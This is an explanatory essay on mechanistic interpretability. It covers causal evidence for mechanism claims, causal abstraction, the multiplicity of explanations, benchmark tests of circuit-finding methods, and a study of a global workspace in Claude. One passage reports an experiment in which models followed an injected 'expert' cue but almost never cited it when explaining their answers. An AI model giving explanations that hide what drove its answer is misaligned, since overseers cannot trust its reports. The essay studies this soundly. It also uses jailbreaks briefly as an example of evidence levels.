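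An explanation can also reveal failures that testing misses. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this, and knowing that the label influenced the answer doesn't explain why it did. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other objects. These responses alone don't prove that the written word acts through those neurons, but researchers could test this by suppressing them and checking whether CLIP recognises the labelled apple.

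### From relevance to role

Hu and colleagues organise the steps towards a mechanism claim into five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study (a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a whole population) as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the computation uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
4. Distinguish the roles of the components from the organisation that connects them.
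5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and models, and use it to reconsider the original choice of what to study.

A result depends partly on how researchers measured it. Activation patching, for example, can give different results depending on how researchers alter the prompt and score the output.

The first principle matters because a method can succeed at one level while the explanation lies at another. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode details of a task from a population of neurons after leaving out every neuron that was selective on its own, so anyone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed the information carried by the rest.

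The third principle concerns a gap that most ablation studies leave open. Suppose a user asks for the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and ablating one attention head stops the model from answering "the euro". The head matters, but it could be doing several different things. A researcher can test them by copying in the head's output from other prompts:

| What the head might do | Copied from a prompt about the currency of the country with Tokyo Tower | Copied from a prompt about the language of the country with the Eiffel Tower |
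|---|---|---|
| Bring in the country | The answer becomes "the yen" | No change |
| Bring in the request for a currency | No change | The answer becomes "French" |
| Supply a signal of the size that later layers expect | No change | No change |

Ablation would damage the answer in all three cases. The copied outputs distinguish them because each proposed role leads to a different prediction.

### From roles to organisation

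Even a complete list of components' roles does not show how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the motor-cortex experiment in mice. Before the experiment, there were at least three possibilities: each hemisphere might have sustained its activity entirely by itself, each might have needed the other to keep going, or the two might have held partly redundant copies of the plan for a movement. The experiment found that a briefly silenced hemisphere recovered its plan unless researchers had silenced the other hemisphere too.

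The results fit two linked copies of the plan, one in each hemisphere. The silenced hemisphere should not have recovered if each worked alone, and both should have lost the plan if each needed the other. The plan did not return when both were silenced, which also helps to rule out a third region that restores it from outside.

The corresponding experiment in a language model would ablate two heads separately and then together, and check after each ablation whether "France" still reaches the final position. This check matters because two different organisations can produce the same final answer.

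Under the fifth principle, an explanation can be right at one level and wrong at another. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. Similarly, two sparse autoencoders trained separately may learn different features that span much the same part of activation space. A claim about the algorithm or the shared space may therefore hold up even when a claim about an individual feature, such as "feature 4,812", does not.

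The principles identify what remains unknown after each kind of result. They don't set a standard for how much evidence is enough.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often make one kind of causal claim but give evidence for a weaker kind. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder", which ranks questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safety training.

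| Kind of question | What researchers do | What they can conclude | What they can't conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Predict refusals from activations | Refusal is decodable at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replace activations and compare refusal rates | Changing them changes refusal on the prompts tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
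| Counterfactual | Take one successful jailbreak and find a change that would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one row does not justify a claim from the next row. For example, a sparse autoencoder's accurate reconstructions are evidence of association, but they don't show that its features are the model's own concepts or the only good way to divide up its activations.

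A researcher can check how changing one activation would affect a deterministic model's output by running the model on the same prompt with and without the change. Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision therefore seems too strong for claims about activations. Counterfactuals about concepts are much harder to verify. To learn what the model would have done if it had considered a request harmless, the researcher has to know that the edit changed only that judgement.

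They also recommend stating which hypotheses the evidence cannot tell apart, such as sentiment and topic when a researcher's texts always change both together.

An experiment on models' explanations of their own answers shows how easily a generic effect can be mistaken for a specific one. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often when the sentence was added. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested gave the expert's opinion as a reason in at most 1.8% of cases. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the models still used the added sentence when they wrote these explanations.

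In the strongest case, a direction recovered the cue from the activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a matched random direction. But intervening on a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels, which contained no information about which option the expert had named, reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. A researcher who had used only the random direction as a control would probably have concluded that the model used the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these interventions did not establish that the model used it, since the cue could have influenced the explanation by a route they missed.

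### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction gives researchers an exact way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. They write the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from others, and map each variable to part of the network's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on any of its variables has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes this as an account of what it means for any system, including a brain, to implement a computation.

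The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the algorithm and the network on a base input, but give one variable the value it would have on a different input, the source. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it first calculates S = a + b and then adds c. If the base is (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. If the source is (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the answer is 15.

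1. In the algorithm, keep the base input but set S to 9. The answer is 9 + 3 = 12.
2. In the network, copy the activations that supposedly hold S from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
3. Compare the two answers. If the researcher is right, the network will also answer 12, although neither input adds up to 12.

The second step is ordinary activation patching. Causal abstraction adds an algorithm that predicts the exact result. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the share of answers that match the prediction, called interchange intervention accuracy.

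The choice of inputs matters, as this example happens to show. Suppose the network really calculates T = b + c first and then adds a. If the researcher copies the activations that hold T and believes that they hold S, the result is 1 + 11, which is also 12. A different source separates the two algorithms:

| Source | Result if the copied activations hold a + b | Result if they hold b + c |
|---|---|---|
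| (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| (4, 5, 9) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

Another check is to copy S from the source (2, 1, 8), whose first two numbers also add up to 3. The answer should stay at 6. If it changes, the copied activations contain something besides S.

A network can store S without giving it separate entries in the activation. Suppose it stores h₁ = S + c and h₂ = S − c, and outputs h₁. For the base input, S = 3 and c = 3, so the activation is (6, 0). For the source input (4, 5, 6), S = 9 and c = 6, so the activation is (15, 3). Combining the source's S with the base's c should give 9 + 3 = 12, but copying h₁ from the source gives 15 and copying h₂ gives 6. We can still change S alone, because S is the average of the two entries and c is half their difference. Changing S from 3 to 9 while keeping c at 3 gives the activation (12, 6), and the network outputs 12.

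Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically, using gradient descent to find a rotation of the activations under which the swaps have the predicted effects. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both are mismatched. Psychologists had proposed an algorithm for this task that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of individual neurons in the network, but they could match it to the activations after a rotation.

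### Many explanations of one small network

A perfect match would be more convincing if only one algorithm could achieve it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this:

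| A, B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm calculates both "A or B" and "A and B", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another calculates both "A but not B" and "B but not A", then outputs 1 if either is true. The two algorithms always give the same output but have different intermediate steps.

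The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. They found 85 perfect ones, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each and 45,543 in total. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where interchange interventions worked every time. They found such places for both algorithms, with 159 perfect mappings in total.

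The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm in different places, and some of these cases could reflect real redundancy in the network. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so there are few on which a proposed algorithm could fail. Training one network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, which suggests that richer behaviour leaves fewer possible explanations. But nobody has shown that it leaves only one in a large language model. The finding that two different algorithms can both pass a perfect interchange test does not depend on the totals.

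### When any algorithm fits

The mapping can also perform computation that the explanation attributes to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if researchers allow mappings of any complexity, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, under a few assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. Every possible output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must have enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

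The problem resembles the one with very large probes. Since every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complex mapping can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variable itself and select an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The match then reflects what the mapping can compute, even though the network may never calculate the variable.

The paper's experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, a model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The researchers used complex nonlinear mappings to match a simple algorithm for this task to Pythia models, and reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. They also matched it, though less accurately, to small trained models that could not do the task.

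Restricting the mapping to a rotation or another linear function avoids the theorem, but false matches can still occur. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism that should not exist in a model of English: using the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb ("the man is", "the woman are"). They found a linear mapping for Pythia 1B under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the verb. The mapping combined a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects with an unrelated direction that controls the verb. The subspace patching illusion works in much the same way, but it depends on a normally inactive pathway, whereas both of these directions can be active in ordinary text.

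A gender-to-plural mechanism is implausible, so Sutter and colleagues also tested a plausible one. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 because 7 + 4 is more than 9. The researchers found a two-dimensional part of Llama 3.1 8B's activations that seemed to hold this carried 1. Replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind usually worked. But removing the same two dimensions only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random ones left it at about 99.1%. Self-repair could have hidden some of the damage. Even so, this is good evidence that the researchers had found a way to control the answer rather than the step the model normally uses to carry.

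### Replies to the problem of too many explanations

One reply is to allow only simple mappings. This is partly justified in a transformer, where the next layer can read linear information in a single step. In the Pythia experiments, linear mappings also tracked the model's real ability more closely than complex ones did, although they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task. But a network might store a variable nonlinearly, and a linear search would then miss it. Researchers have found nonlinear storage in small recurrent networks. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model, while *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly and advises deciding case by case.

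Another reply is to test the explanation on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can match to it. But they argue that not all of these algorithms explain its behaviour, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs that were not used to find the mapping. For instance, if a model really compares a price with two limits, the same variables should work when the price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars. The complex mappings in the mango task failed this test when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

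The two replies together don't cover every case. The mappings in *Parasite Features* were linear and worked on held-out prompts. Sutter and colleagues exposed the false carrying step with an ablation and by showing that the direction separating the inputs was orthogonal to the one that changed the answer. In a real case of subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned. So an explanation needs to pass tests of normal operation as well as tests of control.

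Some philosophers would question whether there has to be a single explanation. A description of a network's algorithm and a description of its attention heads can both be correct, because they answer different questions. This can resolve many apparent conflicts, but not the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues held the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed. They also mention that researchers could instead add stricter requirements, such as evidence that the omitted parts make no difference, or settle for explanations that are useful for prediction and control.

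It may be more practical to claim only what all the surviving explanations share. If 20 mappings place the same algorithm in slightly different parts of a layer, the evidence supports the algorithm and the layer but not an exact location. If two algorithms survive, a researcher can report both and look for an input on which their predictions differ, such as (4, 5, 9) in the sum example.

### Criteria for a mechanism claim

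The table combines these requirements with the controls from earlier experiments. A study that claims only presence or use doesn't have to meet all of them.

| Criterion | Evidence that would meet it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation has a definite target | A stated behaviour and range of prompts, with predictions made in advance | Researchers redefine the behaviour whenever a prediction fails |
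| The information is present | A probe works on held-out data that separates the property from its usual companions | The probe follows a companion, such as topic, when the two come apart |
| The model uses it | Changing the information changes the output as predicted, and by more than a direction fitted to scrambled labels does | The scrambled direction works as well, or nothing changes although a positive control shows that the method works |
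| Each part has a stated role | Interventions give the results that one role predicts and its rivals do not | A rival role predicts the same results |
| The organisation is known | Blocking a proposed link changes the intermediate steps that depend on it and spares the others | Those steps continue as normal, and no backup route explains why |
| The algorithm matches the network | Interchange interventions succeed on many pairs of inputs, including pairs that separate rival algorithms | The same search matches the algorithm equally well to a network with random weights |
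| The mechanism works in normal operation | Removing the proposed parts impairs the behaviour on ordinary prompts | The behaviour survives, and tests for redundancy find no replacement |
| The explanation generalises | The same mapping predicts results for new names, formats and contexts | The mapping works only on inputs like those used to find it |
| The claim is no more specific than the evidence | Researchers have tested plausible rivals and report those that survive | An incompatible explanation of the same kind passes every test |

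## Do the methods recover a mechanism already known?

Explanations of language models are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can test their methods on a system people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with a computer chip.

### A chip as a laboratory animal

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An almost identical version ran the Atari Video Computer System. Other researchers had photographed its silicon under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and wire at every moment.

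Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, for example, it sends them from registers, which store one byte each, to an arithmetic unit. The unit contains one-bit adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped that the methods of neuroscience would lead towards a description like this.

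As the chip's "behaviours", they used three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played them. The simulator was too slow and had no controller, so the researchers recorded the first ten seconds of each game after start-up. They treated a transistor's switching on as the spike of a neuron and applied standard analyses:

| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring analysis | Several "types" of transistor, grouped by their connections | The chip has only one physical type |
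| Tuning curves | A few transistors' activity depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs looked almost independent, but the group was strongly coordinated | Very simple interactions produced this brain-like pattern |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
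| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results; in Donkey Kong, two parts of the decoder communicate | The first is true and the second is false |
| Dimensionality reduction | Some components of the activity followed the clock and the read-write signal | These signals are real and important |

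The last method came closest to success. It described the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six patterns that grew and faded over time. Jonas and Kording compared these patterns with 25 signals they knew the chip used, and found good matches for the clock and for whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. The matches support the true claim that these signals are present, but they don't explain what the chip does at each tick of the clock.

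### The "Donkey Kong transistors"

For the lesion test, the researchers forced each transistor in turn to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game:

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors.)

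A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons like these might mistakenly call them Donkey Kong cells or Pitfall cells. Suppose that, before the first frame, only Donkey Kong checks whether a sum has exceeded 255, the largest number that fits in one byte. If the transistor that signals this gets stuck, only Donkey Kong fails. But the transistor signals that a sum is too large whichever game is running, so a fourth game might need it, and Pitfall might need it a minute later. Likewise, some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may be essential after the first frame.

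The lesion results correctly showed that each of the 186 transistors was necessary for one game to start. It would be a mistake to infer from this what any of those transistors does, which a mechanistic explanation has to establish.

### Was the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording argue that if the usual methods couldn't explain a chip even with complete data, then complete data on a brain would not be enough either, since the chip is smaller and more orderly and has no random noise. The argument applies even more directly to language models, because researchers already have every weight and activation.

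One objection is that engineers designed the chip, whereas brains and language models learn. All programs on the chip share the same arithmetic unit, so there was no reason to expect a part that served only one game. Learning can produce more specialised parts. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* describes a network that the psychologist Katharina Dobs and her colleagues trained to recognise both faces and objects. Disabling some of its units impaired one ability and not the other. Jonas and Kording accept that people should be sceptical about generalising from chips to brains, but they see little reason to think that the methods would be more meaningful on brains. Results like Dobs's are a reason to think that lesions, at least, would be.

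The choice of behaviours also made the test harder, because starting a game involves many kinds of computation at once. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, the lesions would have picked out the parts needed for that operation. Jonas and Kording agree, but they chose not to write special programs because neuroscientists can't make an animal's brain run only one computation. Interpretability researchers can get closer to isolating a single computation by using pairs of prompts that differ in one respect.

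The study could also have included better experiments. A researcher who suspected that certain wires carried the first number in an addition could copy their state from one sum into another and predict the new total. The study ran no such tests, so it is evidence against passive recording and single lesions but little evidence about activation patching or interchange interventions. These tests need a hypothesis, though. Jonas and Kording point out that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* treats the study mainly as an illustration of overgeneralising from experiments. On that reading, a tuning curve from Space Invaders can be accurate for that game, and the mistake is expecting it to hold elsewhere.

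### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Lindsay considers artificial neural networks a better test than a chip because they learn and their units combine many weighted inputs, as neurons do. Lindsay also sees an advantage in not knowing how the network works, because researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing, and a test system with a simple answer favours methods that look for simple answers.

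When the mechanism isn't already known, researchers can test an analysis by whether it leads to a correct prediction. Lindsay proposes four grades, depending on whether the analysis shows nothing interpretable, offers some intuition, suggests a specific new experiment, or suggests one that then confirms the idea. For example, an analysis of a network that reads noisy handwritten digits might separate activity related to the digit from activity related to the noise. If the separation is real, removing the noise-related activity should make the network more accurate. Researchers would choose the methods and networks in advance and publish failures as well as successes.

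In 2023 Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau renewed this proposal in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, arguing that artificial networks would provide "a much-needed test" of neuroscience's tools. Existing results give some reason for concern about those tools. The Transmitter reports that Lindsay's team found neurons in an image network that responded only to certain objects, but tracing the flow of information showed that these neurons had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognise things. Methods that compare whole systems also have limits. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) asked whether a network's success at reproducing brain responses validates its architecture, and showed that similarity scores are of limited use for identifying an architecture's higher-level features.

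### Programs compiled into transformers

Researchers can also know a transformer's mechanism in advance if they build the transformer from a program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this. A person writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to attention heads and MLPs, and the compiler calculates, without training, weights that make a transformer run the program.

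Their main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". For the input "xacx", the steps are:

| Step | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An MLP marks each "x" with a 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An attention head averages the marks up to each position | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The residual stream has 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. Tracr reserves separate entries for each variable throughout the network, so anyone can see where each one is.

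As in the "goal" or "profit" example, a probe can decode information here that the network does not use. The network never erases the entries for the input, so a linear probe on the final layer could tell "a" from "c" perfectly, although the program treats them exactly the same.

Lindner and colleagues suggested using such models to test probes, gradient-based attribution and causal tracing, but left those tests to others. They acknowledged that the models may not be realistic, since most of a compiled model's weights are zero and its variables never share directions, though features in trained networks often do. To make the models more realistic, they trained a projection to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and made less important ones overlap.

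### Networks trained to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used training to get a more natural network with a known circuit. They assigned each step of an algorithm to an attention head or MLP in a new transformer. During training, they made interchange interventions on both the algorithm and the transformer, and adjusted the transformer's weights until the results matched.

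This is not quite enough, because the network can still perform calculations that the algorithm leaves out. Suppose a network is meant to calculate 3x + 2 in one component, but two other components add x and −x to the output. The extra terms cancel, so the network's answers are right and swapping the main component's value always has the predicted effect. But swapping the value of just one extra component changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the values of components outside the intended circuit, and penalised the network whenever its output changed.

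The collection has 86 networks. In the 16 studied most closely, swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output. Setting components to zero was less reassuring, and in one network, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. The circuits may not be entirely accurate, or zeroing may have put the networks into states they never normally enter.

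A common test of circuits could also lead researchers to reject the right explanation of these networks. In this test, researchers set everything outside a proposed circuit to its average value and check whether the network still works. When Gupta and colleagues did this with the intended circuits, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the task of calculating the fraction of "x" tokens, accuracy was 0% when answers had to be within 0.05 of the correct value and 84% when they had to be within 0.25.

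The researchers then ran five methods for finding circuits on the 16 networks. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection that makes little difference. It did significantly better than three of the others, but not better than edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the importance of all the connections from several gradient calculations. The simpler version of edge attribution patching did worst. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score from the simpler version about 91% of the time.

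Earlier comparisons had found no clear difference between ACDC and one of the methods it beat here. But those comparisons relied partly on circuits worked out by hand, which can be wrong. The best-known of these describes how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside this circuit affected the output more than some components inside it.

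### Scores on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared a wider range of methods. For one part of their benchmark, they trained a network with a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Each method ranked the network's connections by importance. Here the AUROC measures how well that ranking separates the circuit's connections from the rest:

| Method | AUROC |
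|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 |
| Edge attribution patching, compared with average activations | 0.78 |
| A learned mask that switches connections off | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes, which involve no intervention | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 |
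| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

The best methods recovered much of the circuit but also made mistakes. A random ranking should score about 0.5 but scored 0.44, so small differences in score on this one network mean little.

Exact patching's low score in the last row is surprising, because it measures what the attribution methods only estimate. Because it is slow, Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the low score. It also tests one connection at a time, so it can miss the effect of changing several together.

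The benchmark's other models have no known circuit. For these, the researchers scored each proposed circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for an altered prompt. In "circuit" only the circuit works normally, in "full" the whole model does, and in "empty" nothing does. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 3 with the circuit and 0 with nothing, faithfulness is 0.75. The researchers then averaged the distance between faithfulness and 1 across circuits of many sizes, so the best possible score is 0. Exact patching scored best for GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, with 0.02 against 0.75 for random circuits. Yet it did worse than random at finding the known circuit for the same task in the other network. The networks differ, so the results don't directly contradict each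 other, but they are a reason not to assume that a faithful circuit is the correct one.

Another part of the benchmark tested whether methods could locate a variable in a proposed algorithm, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, interchange interventions gave the predicted result 77% of the time with distributed alignment search, 66% with selected neurons and 58% with selected sparse-autoencoder features. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions. The sparse-autoencoder result is more disappointing, since researchers train sparse autoencoders to find meaningful units and they did no better than neurons.

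Every method did poorly on the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The best average was 54% in Llama, and the results for Gemma 2 2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may store it nonlinearly. Nobody can tell which from these scores, because the algorithm was only a hypothesis about these models. On a compiled transformer known to compute the carry, the same scores would have shown that the methods had failed.

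### From small networks to large ones

Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis because a method that can't find circuits in these small networks won't find them in the largest models either. Jonas and Kording reason the same way about chips and brains. This inference works only if the test system is easier in every way that matters to the method, and the small networks may not be. Their gradients were unusually small, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they matched the algorithm perfectly. That could explain why the simpler attribution method failed on them, and the method might not fail on an ordinary language model. Versions of it scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on the known circuit in the 2025 benchmark. If rankings can change this much between small networks, they don't reliably predict rankings on large ones.

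Success in these small networks is even less likely to carry over to a language model. Each of these networks performs one task, while a language model performs many with the same weights. Features in a large model overlap more, and other components may take over when researchers remove one. Even among the small networks, ACDC generally found circuits more easily in compiled transformers than in trained ones. Finding the right circuit in a small network does show that a method can work under favourable conditions, which a comparison with random weights cannot show.

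The builders of a test network also decide what kind of answer it contains. In InterpBench, the answer is always a set of attention heads and MLPs. If a language model's real mechanism is spread across directions that many components share, a method could do well on the benchmark and still be unsuited to finding that mechanism. Lindsay's approach avoids this problem because it tests predictions about networks that nobody designed, but it can't show that a successful explanation is the only one. Researchers could combine the two approaches by hiding a trained network's answer from the people who analyse it.

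Both benchmarks mainly test methods for finding circuits and causal variables. Neither ranks linear probes, functional localisers or representational similarity analysis, the methods that language-model researchers share most directly with neuroscience. The better scores on these benchmarks are therefore little evidence of how often a good probe or a selective unit leads to the right mechanism.

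## Has a global workspace been found in Claude?

Researchers have no known program to check an explanation of Claude against, so they can test one only by making predictions that might fail. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested many predictions from a theory of human consciousness. They concluded in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has a small set of internal representations that work much like the "global workspace" some neuroscientists think the brain has.

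### What the theory predicts

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. On his account, the brain contains many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly without awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. People can normally keep their balance without the workspace, but they need it to choose a meal for a guest with a nut allergy, because information about the allergy has to reach the processes that read the menu, weigh the options and speak to the waiter.

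Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a neuronal version of the theory. In it, cells with long-range connections amplify the selected information, sustain it through loops of activity and spread it across the cortex. The researchers expect this spread to be sudden, and neuroscientists call it ignition. A very faint image produces a wave of activity that soon dies away, while a slightly stronger one sets off widespread activity after about a quarter of a second. An image at the threshold may cause ignition on one trial and not on the next.

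In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "conscious". Information is *access conscious* if a person can use it freely in reasoning, action and speech. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if being in it feels like something. Gurnee and colleagues make claims only about access. They looked for representations that a model can report, call up on request, reason with, and use for many purposes, but that its routine processing does not need.

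### The Jacobian lens

To find these representations, the researchers started with the first property, report. They asked which directions in a model's activations make it more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the final activation at position t′ changes when someone slightly changes each entry of the layer-ℓ activation at position t. The average covers all positions t, the same and later positions t′, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main subject, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.) To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then by the unembedding matrix W_U, with which the model normally turns its final activation into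 a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is one token's *J-lens vector*, the direction that, on average, promotes that token.

The averaging matters because it can cancel out effects that differ between texts. Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation has two entries. Raising the first by 1 raises the later score for "spider" by 2 in every text. Raising the second by 1 raises that score by 3 in half of all texts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. The average effects are 2 and 0, so the J-lens vector for "spider" is (2, 0). Ignoring the rescaling, an activation of (1.5, 4) gets a "spider" score of 3, all of it from the first entry, even though the second has a larger effect in any single text.

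An older method, the logit lens, omits J_ℓ and applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the last one. This works well near the end of the network but badly in earlier layers. When a prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" lower down.

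The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so combining enough J-lens vectors can produce virtually any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of activations that are sums of positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. They split an activation into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

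They can also edit an activation with these vectors. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of each vector the activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged.

### Report and control on request

In the simplest test, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens list just before Claude gave that answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" vector, Claude answered "Rugby". This is hardly surprising, since they had chosen vectors that make the model say particular words.

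The result of a second test was less predictable. Using a version of Lindsey's injected-thought experiment, the researchers added the vector for "lightning" to the user's message and asked Claude what thought it had detected. Claude named the injected concept in most trials. The word did not become likely before that point in Claude's reply, so the vector did not simply push the model to say "lightning" as soon as possible.

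To test control on request, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" topped the J-lens list across a range of layers. When they asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" at later layers. Without such instructions, the target concepts almost never appeared.

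That comparison makes the control look better than it is, because mentioning a concept in the prompt was nearly as effective as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about a concept made little difference either. But describing the concept as irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often than a bare mention did, which is better evidence that instructions can regulate what enters the J-space.

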